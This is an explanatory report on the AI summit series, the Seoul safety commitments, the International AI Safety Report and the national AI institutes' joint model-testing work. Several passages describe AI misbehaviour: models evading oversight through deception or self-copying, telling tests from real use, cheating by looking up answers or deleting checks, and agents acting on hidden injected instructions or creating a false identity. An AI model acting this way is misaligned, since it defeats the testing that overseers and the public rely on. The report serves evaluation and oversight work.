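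The ministers' group was larger, with 27 countries and the EU. Mexico and New Zealand took part, while Brazil, China and Ireland, all present at Bletchley, did not sign the statement. China, one of the two leading AI powers, therefore had no part in the most specific promise governments have made in the summit series.

This promise concerned thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a developer must do something different, such as add safeguards or stop. Ministers acknowledged that governments had a role in identifying the point at which a model's risks would be severe without proper safeguards. For example, they said, a model might meaningfully help a terrorist group or other non-state actor develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

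Ministers also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. The UK government announced in a press release that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers' own wording was more cautious, since they stated an ambition to develop proposals but did not commit to adopting any.

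### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Companies made a parallel but firmer promise in Seoul. Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. Nine of the sixteen were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

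Each company undertook to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the French summit. The framework should explain how the company would:

1. assess the risks of a frontier model across its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them, and track how close a model comes
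3. keep risks within those thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or protecting unreleased model weights
4. respond if a model reaches a threshold, and continue only if the risk left after safeguards stays below it

The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep risks below the thresholds.

Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to give a person with basic training substantial help in making a known biological weapon. Its testers find that a new model can do this. The company adds filters to block such requests and asks the testers to try to get past them. If they fail, the company may judge that the remaining risk is below its threshold and release the model. If they succeed and the company cannot fix the problem, its commitment requires it to hold the model back.

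In this example the company chooses the threshold, designs the test and interprets the result. The text limits this freedom somewhat by saying that a company should explain how it chose its thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and define the thresholds so that it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. Thresholds should also reflect input from "trusted actors", including the company's home government "as appropriate".

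Other provisions loosen these requirements. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. They can keep information private if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets more than the public benefit justifies, though they should still share more detail with trusted actors. Companies also don't have to set the same risk thresholds, which makes the "high" and "critical" ratings in Microsoft's and OpenAI's reports to the OECD hard to compare.

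The list of signatories later grew. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. According to the regulatory news service MLex (2025), the new signatories were the American firms Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI. They brought the total to 20, including three Chinese firms.

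Other Chinese developers made similar promises at home in December 2024, when 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, the commitments resemble the Seoul text in language and content, and include promises to red-team for severe threats and to disclose what frontier models can and cannot do. These firms were therefore moving towards the Seoul approach even though the Chinese government had not endorsed the ministers' statement.

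In 2025, 12 companies worldwide published or updated frameworks of this kind, according to Bengio and colleagues. Some companies therefore acted on their side of the Seoul agreement, though the count doesn't measure the quality of the individual frameworks.

### Paris: investment, inclusion and two refusals

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened its scope. The declaration called for AI that is "open, inclusive, and ethical", according to Computing's *UK and US decline to back AI pact*. It covered access to the technology, the future of work and sustainability. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* noted that the declaration also recorded the first discussion of AI's energy consumption at a summit.

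France and the EU also used the summit to attract investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned private investment in French AI, and the European Commission presented a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. Germany's international broadcaster, DW, reported that Macron supported cutting red tape in his closing speech but argued that AI still needed regulation for people to trust it.

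About 60 countries signed, including China and India, as did the EU and the African Union. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine.

The US government gave no formal explanation, so its position has to be inferred from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime" and cautioned other countries against cheap technology from authoritarian states. He left before Macron's closing address.

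The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security. Five months later, a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and noted that the United Kingdom had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. In LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), Downing Street denied following the American lead.

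Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to identify what in the text the government disagreed with. Within days of the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its stress on security. But it never published alternative wording that it would have signed, so outsiders cannot test its explanation by comparing the texts.

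### New Delhi: seven themes, mostly "taken note of"

India's summit was the first in the series to be held in the Global South, and by far the largest. Organisers admitted about 300,000 people, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), which described the event as closer to a trade show than a policy conference. The declaration has seven themes, or "chakras". The table lists these themes and their initiatives, from the official text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

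| Theme | Initiative | How governments endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources | "Take note" |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI elsewhere | "Take note" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice | "Recognize the development of" |
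| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "Take note" |
| Access for social empowerment | Platform for exchanging knowledge on AI adoption | "Take note of the development of" |
| Human capital | Principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook | "Take note" |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook | "Recognize" the principles; "take note" of the playbook |

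In diplomatic language, to take note of something is to acknowledge it without approving or disapproving. Governments that endorsed the declaration therefore did not agree to join any of these initiatives, fund them or change a policy because of them. The word "voluntary" recurs throughout. A health ministry might use the Impact Commons to find a diagnostic tool that had worked in another country, but no government has promised to put one there.

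The list of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration grew after the summit. During the event, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of at least 70 signatories and hoped for more than 80. He told reporters that there was already wide consensus on the text and that India was "just trying to maximize the number", according to the US news site Common Dreams. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsers when the summit closed, and Vikaspedia, an Indian government information portal, later put the number at 91. The ministry's official list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

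China, Iran, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. China did so despite being "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* for TIME magazine. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye did not endorse the declaration. Neither is known to have given a public reason.

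The United States endorsed the New Delhi text a year after refusing the Paris one, though its official position on international rules had not softened. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led the delegation, told the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". Brookings suggests that the administration may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing international rules and new governing bodies. On this reading, the United States could sign in New Delhi because the text imposed no obligations on it.

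In New Delhi, companies also made new commitments to share data on how people use AI and to improve its performance in under-represented languages. Indian officials called these "frontier AI commitments", almost the same name as the Seoul document, but the New Delhi commitments made no overt reference to earlier work on severe risks, according to Perrigo.

### What became of the thresholds

The threshold for severe risk shows how a promise can fade in a summit series without a secretariat. At Bletchley, governments agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they needed better ways to measure it, but they did not propose a limit. In Seoul, ministers planned to identify the level at which risks become severe and to have proposals ready in about nine months. Companies meanwhile agreed to set their own limits.

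The proposals were due before Paris, but the governments that met there adopted no shared threshold. Their declaration commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but it did not renew the ministers' plan or set a new deadline. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration, which would have weakened any such plan, since both had signed the Seoul statement and most of the companies concerned are American.

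The governments' declaration in New Delhi dropped the subject and does not contain the words "threshold", "risk" or "safety". In the closest passage, on security, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks.

Outside the declarations, company frameworks still use thresholds, and the OECD's revised questionnaire covers them. In a February 2026 foreword to that year's *International AI Safety Report*, Vaishnaw described thresholds and "if-then" commitments as practical ways to reduce severe failures. An if-then commitment binds a developer to a particular safeguard if a model shows a particular ability. His government's declaration, published the same month, mentions neither thresholds nor if-then commitments.

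Governments dropped their part of the Seoul promise, while companies kept theirs, at least formally. Ministers had wanted to help decide when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards, but in most countries the developer now makes that decision.

### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley has lasted better. Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has chaired it from the start. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, where ministers welcomed the effort to build a shared evidence base and asked to see the final version before the next summit. The first full edition, published in January 2025, drew on 100 experts and on 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025).

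AI was changing too fast for an annual report to keep up, so the team published two shorter updates in late 2025. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the updates were meant to keep decision-makers informed between editions. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

Governments take part in the report but don't control its text. For the 2026 edition, according to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries (including China), the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member of an expert advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback. The more than 30 writers, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, had full discretion over the report's content. Senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reviewed drafts.

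The United Kingdom has a larger role in the International AI Safety Report than other governments do. It commissioned the report, owns the copyright, and provides part of the secretariat through its AI Security Institute. Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, provides the rest. PR Newswire carried the announcement from Montreal (*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

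The United States is not on the 2026 panel. According to Bengio, it commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version, although the 2025 edition had named the US Department of Commerce. The administration has not explained why, and its general withdrawal from international bodies may be as much a reason as any objection to the findings. American researchers still helped write the report, which covers American companies' products in detail, so the US absence does little harm to the scientific content. But it gives officials in Washington less reason to treat the report as a common reference.

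The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, whereas the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's new scientific panel. They also added forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to show a range of possible futures.

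The International AI Safety Report does not make policy recommendations. It is written for officials who face an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. For example, the report finds that some models now distinguish between a test and real use, which makes test results less reliable. Officials considering whether to require safety tests before release must decide for themselves whether that is a reason for stricter tests, different rules or waiting.

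This restraint probably helps explain why governments with very different policies can all nominate experts, but it also makes the report easy to ignore. By comparison, governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, which slows the work but makes the wording harder for them to disown. No government has approved the text of the AI report, and the summits have no procedure for responding to its findings.

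### Did the series abandon safety?

Many observers concluded that the Paris summit had moved away from safety. An opinion article in The Straits Times said that safety and governance had become much less of a priority there, mainly because of American pressure, though it accepted that the French hosts had set the tone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, felt that the summit had turned away from risk in favour of "commercial opportunities". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity", according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that G7 leaders have also scaled back their concerns about safety in favour of prosperity.

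The declarations bear the critics out. Governments wrote about catastrophic harm in 2023, about specific dangerous capabilities in 2024, and about neither in 2026.

Defenders of the later summits reply that a narrow agenda suited the few countries that build frontier models. Most governments have more immediate concerns, such as whether their people can afford AI and whether it works in their languages. Brookings attributes the shift to a widespread wish to benefit from AI and a fear of being left out. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, welcomed New Delhi's slogan of welfare and happiness for all, and told Perrigo that no credible summit in the West would have used it. On this view, a broader agenda gave many more governments a reason to attend, and they can return to harder subjects once they are attending.

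The broader agenda may help explain why more countries joined. The number endorsing the main text rose from 28 at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi, and most of the newcomers do not build frontier models. The agenda explains less about the countries that do. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was mostly about safety, but the United States refused to sign the Paris text, whose agenda was already broad. The American administration had changed between those two summits. Between Paris and New Delhi, the main change was that the declaration committed countries to less.

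The United Kingdom rejected the Paris text for being vague on global governance and weak on national security. It later endorsed the New Delhi text, which does not mention national security and offers no clearer plan for governance.

It also matters which governments take part. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that companies develop frontier systems almost entirely in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, so there is little to force a global conversation. Signatures from sixty more countries cannot limit a model if the government with authority over its developer does not want limits. But such models still affect those countries, which could use their own laws and purchasing power to influence how companies deploy them.

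The critics' case is weaker for work that began at the summits and continued elsewhere. The scientific report focuses more closely on frontier risks than it did in 2025, and AI institutes still develop tests together. Brookings argues that safety persists as a practical matter of testing and standards. Specialists can do that work for some time without leaders' attention, but only leaders or legislatures can decide what happens to a model that fails a test.

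### Geneva in 2027 and the Emirates in 2028

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Switzerland would take over from India and that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the government's two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. This returns the word "safe" to the official agenda, alongside the economic aims of Paris and New Delhi. Before the summit, governments, businesses, researchers and civil society will be able to contribute to the preparations through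 a series of events called Road to Geneva.

The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti to coordinate work on the 2027 Geneva AI summit. She led CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund together, from 2016 to 2025. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute, but their money is not to influence the agenda or the political results.

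Switzerland also wants to make the series less dependent on each host. Albert Rosti, a member of the Federal Council, said his country aimed to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The summit will run back to back with AI for Good, the International Telecommunication Union's annual conference. The UN's second Global Dialogue is scheduled for a month earlier in New York, so delegates may be able to carry work from one meeting to the next. The plans the Federal Council announced in August 2026 do not mention a permanent secretariat or risk thresholds, though the agenda leaves room for both.

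## How do national AI institutes agree on ways to test models?

National AI institutes agree on test methods by running tests together, comparing the results and writing down the practices they all accept. Bodies from ten governments have done this since November 2024 through a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By December 2026 they had published three joint exercises, a list of eight principles and a guide for organisations that test models. The guidance is voluntary, and the Network has no regulatory power, so it cannot require a developer to submit a model for testing or to withdraw one that does badly.

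### What an institute does

In April 2024 the British institute (UK AISI) tested publicly available models on hacking, chemistry and biology, the strength of their safeguards and their ability to act autonomously, according to the institute's *Our fourth progress report*. It had more than 30 researchers by then. It also released Inspect, free software that runs evaluations and records the results, which other institutes have since used. Singapore's institute uses a similar toolkit called Moonshot.

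The members have different responsibilities at home. The American institute is part of NIST, and since June 2025 it has had instructions to develop guidelines on AI security and help industry write voluntary standards. The EU takes part through the European Commission's AI Office, which also helps enforce the AI Act. The AI Office's legal powers come from EU law and give the other nine members no authority over companies.

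The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, first met in San Francisco, with the United States as host and first chair. Members set four priorities: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), they also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility, and governments and charities promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The commitments were loose. For example, the Network planned in its mission statement to share results from members' own tests only "as appropriate".

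### Dropping the word "safety"

Three bodies dropped "Safety" from their names in 2025. The British institute replaced it with "Security" on 14 February, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The Network was renamed in December, as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*.

The UK government said the Network's new name reflected its "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. NIST gave a more political reason for CAISI's participation, writing in February 2026 that the centre wanted technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

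The name change did not alter the membership or give the Network new powers. It also affected the joint tests less than one might expect, because they had focused on methods from the start. The institutes that ran the first test said they were not trying to produce safety findings.

The members' stated purpose has become narrower. In 2024 they wanted a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations", but they now describe their task as measuring and evaluating what advanced AI can do. Their 2026 guidance deals largely with capabilities and leaves out tests of safeguards. The new name may not be the reason for this change, since capability tests that a computer can score are also the easiest to standardise.

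### The three joint exercises

| Published | Models | What the institutes tested | Languages | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | 14, in the general-knowledge test | United States, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Responses to harmful requests; hacking (Mistral Large only) | 10, for harmful requests | Singapore, Japan, UK |
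| July 2025 | Two models as agents for fraud and data leaks, two others for hacking | Behaviour and ability of AI agents | 9, for fraud and data leaks | Singapore, UK |

#### A pilot on one model

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone could download. They used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. The institutes knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models, but they wanted to compare procedures.

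On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American institute scored it at 96.4% and the British at 94.8%, but Singapore's first result was 89.9%. The teams shared their code and records, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to differences in their limits on the length of the model's output and in how their software extracted the final answer. A model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong if the limit cuts it off too early or the software misses its answer. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) records that Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the correction.

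The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage and recognise questions the passage doesn't answer. The scores were 73.3 for the UK, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States, on a scale that combines precision and recall. The difference came from how each team prompted the model, not from a bug. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, the Singaporean team added four examples, and the American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent longer refining detailed instructions. The British score is closer to what the model does with little help, and the American score is closer to what it can do with a lot. The institutes found it more informative to report the spread of results across prompts.

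The American institute also ran MMMLU, a general-knowledge test, in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, but the worked examples were all in English. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

#### Harmful requests in ten languages

Members acted on that conclusion in the second exercise, for which they translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran the tests in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions. A third AI model graded the responses, and people from the institutes then checked them in the languages they knew.

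Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that on average 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. They did not disclose which model had which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In a separate run by Japan's institute, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time with Japanese prompts and 26.3% with English ones. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

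The automated grader was less reliable than its overall figures suggest. It disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common disagreement was over responses that gave a warning and then supplied harmful information anyway, which the grader accepted. In one set of 400 Japanese responses, reviewers judged 81 unacceptable, and the grader passed 40 of them. It never rejected a response that the reviewers had accepted. The Japanese team considered it promising as a screening tool, but it missed too many unacceptable responses to replace human review. The reviewers could also see the grader's verdicts while they worked, which may have increased agreement.

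Human judgement caused difficulties too. The Korean institute used four reviewers, who sometimes disagreed and occasionally changed their minds on a second reading. Canada's reviewers found that some prompts did not work as tests under Canadian law. One was meant to check whether a model would help infringe the copyright of a T.S. Eliot poem, but the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there.

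The UK ran Mistral Large on two hacking benchmarks. One was a set of 13,000 prompts from France, and the UK ran each prompt ten times. This time, the members agreed on prompts in advance and all used Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved much of the checking the pilot had needed.

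#### Agents, fraud and hacking

The institutes published their third exercise, on AI agents that could use software tools, for a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. The United States did not take part.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained hidden instructions, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third type, the request was innocent but risky, such as posting a batch of messages when one of them contained a password. The agents used simulated tools, so they sent no real money or data to anyone.

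*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. These are far lower than the figures for conversation in the second exercise, though the models and tasks were different. The pass rates also combine safety with competence. An agent could fail an innocent task because it refused or because it could not operate the tools, and it could avoid harm because it was unable to carry out a harmful task. Canada's reviewers found that agents with Farsi prompts often began a harmful task but failed to finish it, while the same agents completed it in English. The reviewers expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. The French institute concluded that a single pass rate was very hard to interpret and recommended a separate figure for each type of risk.

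Two AI models graded the agents and disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In most languages the graders were too lenient, sometimes passing an agent that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask the user a question. Agents occasionally noticed that their environment was artificial, and one created a false identity while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly.

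The UK led the work on hacking and ran tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The teams gave two openly available models 119 tasks from two benchmarks, made ten attempts at each, and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes, so the teams advised testers to find the point at which a higher token limit stops helping.

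Seah and colleagues report inconsistent findings on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In their detailed results, higher temperatures hurt Model E and hardly affected Model F, but their list of key findings and the British institute's summary reverse the two models. Their advice to try several temperatures before a full test makes sense either way, but the error is a good reason to keep full records. The test environment also had faults, such as missing files, which a keyword search found in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, but the scores may be too low.

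### Who designs the tests and who runs them

All the members take part in the joint exercises, but they do not have equal influence. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) classified each institute's role in each exercise. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, Japan, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests too. The researchers found no record that Canada or Kenya had run a model in any of the three exercises.

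Kenya's role grew from reviewing responses in Kiswahili in the second exercise to also writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments, and Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automated graders were least reliable. Kenya's staff could therefore spot errors in a grader they had not built.

Canada is rich and in a similar position, so money is not the whole explanation. The documents do not show whether either government wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. They found no joint exercise published after July 2025. Since then, the Network has mainly produced written guidance.

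### The eight principles and five open questions

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published what they agreed on the following February. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight principles, in substance:

1. Decide what an evaluation is for before developing or running it.
2. Describe the methods openly enough for others to repeat the work.
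3. Choose settings that suit the aim, whether that is the model's best performance or its performance in normal use.
4. Check the quality of the design and results, for example by reading transcripts, even on a small budget.
5. Report each evaluation separately.
6. Explain the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them.
7. Make results robust, with estimates of uncertainty and realistic test conditions.
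8. Consider how models behave in different languages and cultures.

Several of these principles follow from the joint exercises. Under the third, for instance, the British and American approaches to SQuAD 2.0 are both legitimate, provided each institute explains its aim. The principles are broad enough that two institutes could follow all eight and still get different scores, but readers should be able to find out why.

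The members left five questions open. They had not settled whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. They also had not decided what evaluators with limited resources should do first, how much information to publish, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it.

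By July 2026 three institutes had published their own papers on how to test AI. Canada's institute argued for openness about aims and methods, but for secrecy about material that could help someone build a weapon or bypass safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators to identify the decision a test will inform, then start with quick tests that show whether more work is worthwhile. Singapore's institute explained how to test whole systems in realistic settings using a mix of rules, AI graders and people. The other members have not adopted these papers as common positions.

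### The July 2026 guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first detailed guide, *Best Practice*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guide is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not develop. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers, and assumes that the evaluator uses an existing benchmark.

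The evaluator first states the purpose of the test and defines exactly what it should measure. "Scientific ability" would be too vague, but the ability to answer graduate-level science questions is specific enough to guide the choice of benchmark. The evaluator then surveys the available benchmarks. A benchmark cannot separate strong models if most of them already score close to the maximum, and a model's score may be too high if the questions were in its training data. Evaluators following the guide also look at individual questions and consider whether there are enough for a statistically useful result.

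The next step is the protocol, the full set of procedures for the test. Members advise that scoring should always be the same for every model under comparison, but prompts and settings can differ. Evaluators who want to know how models respond to a particular prompt should use it for every model, while those who want to know the most each model can do may need a different prompt for each.

Finding those prompts is part of capability elicitation, the process of adjusting prompts, tools and settings until a test shows what a model can do. An evaluator who does too little may miss some of the model's abilities. One who keeps changing the prompt until the score rises may end up with a prompt that works only on those questions. The members say that tuning on the questions used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential errors. Their remedy is to divide the benchmark into three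 separate parts. The evaluator experiments on two to five questions, tunes the prompts and settings on roughly 70–80% of the questions, and keeps the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run.

With a benchmark of 200 questions, that might mean four for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final score. If a model answers about half of those 46 correctly, the standard error of its score is more than 7 percentage points. The members note that their percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. An evaluator with a small benchmark therefore has to choose between more careful tuning and a more precise result.

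During the test, evaluators should save the model's inputs and outputs, the grader's decisions, the model version, the company hosting the model and every setting. They should start with small runs to catch faults cheaply. When an AI model does the grading, people should check a representative sample of its decisions. The second and third exercises had shown that this check was necessary.

The advice on debugging covers problems that an average score can hide. A model may cheat by looking up the answers online or deleting the checks it is failing. It may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The hosting company may be running a compressed or badly configured version that performs worse than the original. Evaluators should read transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, and compare their scores with the developer's published ones.

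#### What the guide leaves out

The guide does not explain how to build a new benchmark or interpret results. The lack of guidance on interpretation is striking, since the Network's priorities in 2024 included a common approach to it. The members also excluded tests of agents, although much of the advice applies to them, and tests of safeguards, in which people try to break a model's protections. They left out assessments that need specialist experts, studies of whether AI helps people do a task better, and tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do.

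An evaluator who follows the guide could therefore establish that a model knows a lot about dangerous viruses. They would need other guidance to find out whether its safeguards stop it from sharing that knowledge, or whether it would help an amateur. The members suggest combining several kinds of test and refer readers to other publications on some of the tests the guide leaves out. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the next round of guidance.

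#### The American draft behind it

Much of the guide is based on NIST AI 800-2, a set of practices for automated benchmark tests that CAISI released as a draft for public comment in early 2026. The Network took its three principles for designing a protocol from the draft: comparability, similarity to real use, and cost control. The guide also refers readers to the draft for more detail at most stages. It adds advice specifically for third-party evaluators, especially on elicitation, which NIST calls "performance optimisation".

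The overlap lets evaluators work in the United States and other member countries without learning two conflicting methods. It also gives the United States considerable influence. NIST said the February consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and the guide cites the initial public draft, which NIST may still revise. Neither document is a technical standard like those ISO/IEC publishes.

### An invented example: 48% or 60%?

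Suppose that two institutes test the same model on the same benchmark, which has thousands of questions. Each draws its own random sample of 200. At the first institute, the model answers 96 correctly and scores 48%. At the second it answers 120 correctly and scores 60%. (The institutes and figures are imaginary.)

Some difference is normal, because one sample may happen to contain harder questions. The standard error of the difference is a measure of how large such chance gaps usually are. The two institutes together found 216 correct answers out of 400, or 54%, so the calculation is:

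√(0.54 × 0.46 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points

The 12-point gap between the two institutes' results is about 2.4 times the standard error of roughly 5 points. If their methods were equivalent, a gap at least this large would occur less than 2% of the time, whereas a 4-point gap would not be unusual. Chance is a possible but unlikely explanation, so the institutes should check their settings before either publishes a verdict.

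When two institutes get different scores for a model, they could start by both running the same 200 questions. If the gap disappears, it probably came from using different samples of questions. If it remains, they can compare the model version, host, prompt, output limit and scoring, and change one at a time until the scores match. If one institute cut off long answers, as happened with the maths problems in 2024, reading a few transcripts might reveal it within an hour. If one used a simple prompt and the other a highly refined one, both scores may be correct, and the institutes should publish both and explain what each measures.

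### Do shared methods matter without shared limits?

If the two institutes now agree that the model scores 60%, no action automatically follows. Governments dropped their plan for shared risk thresholds after the Seoul summit, and no member has promised to restrict a model because of a result in a joint exercise. Developers need not use the Network's methods or give it access to their models. Institutes that test models before release, as the British and American ones have done together, rely on separate arrangements. A critic could reasonably conclude that the Network has improved how models are measured, but that nobody has decided which results count as dangerous.

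The institutes say better measurement is useful even before anyone agrees on limits. The British institute argues that governments and businesses need it to assess AI for many different purposes, and that common methods make results easier to compare. A hospital choosing between two models could use comparable scores even if no law set a minimum. Evaluators in different countries could also check each other's work. Some rules already depend on sound testing. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, for example, evaluations should be valid and reproducible.

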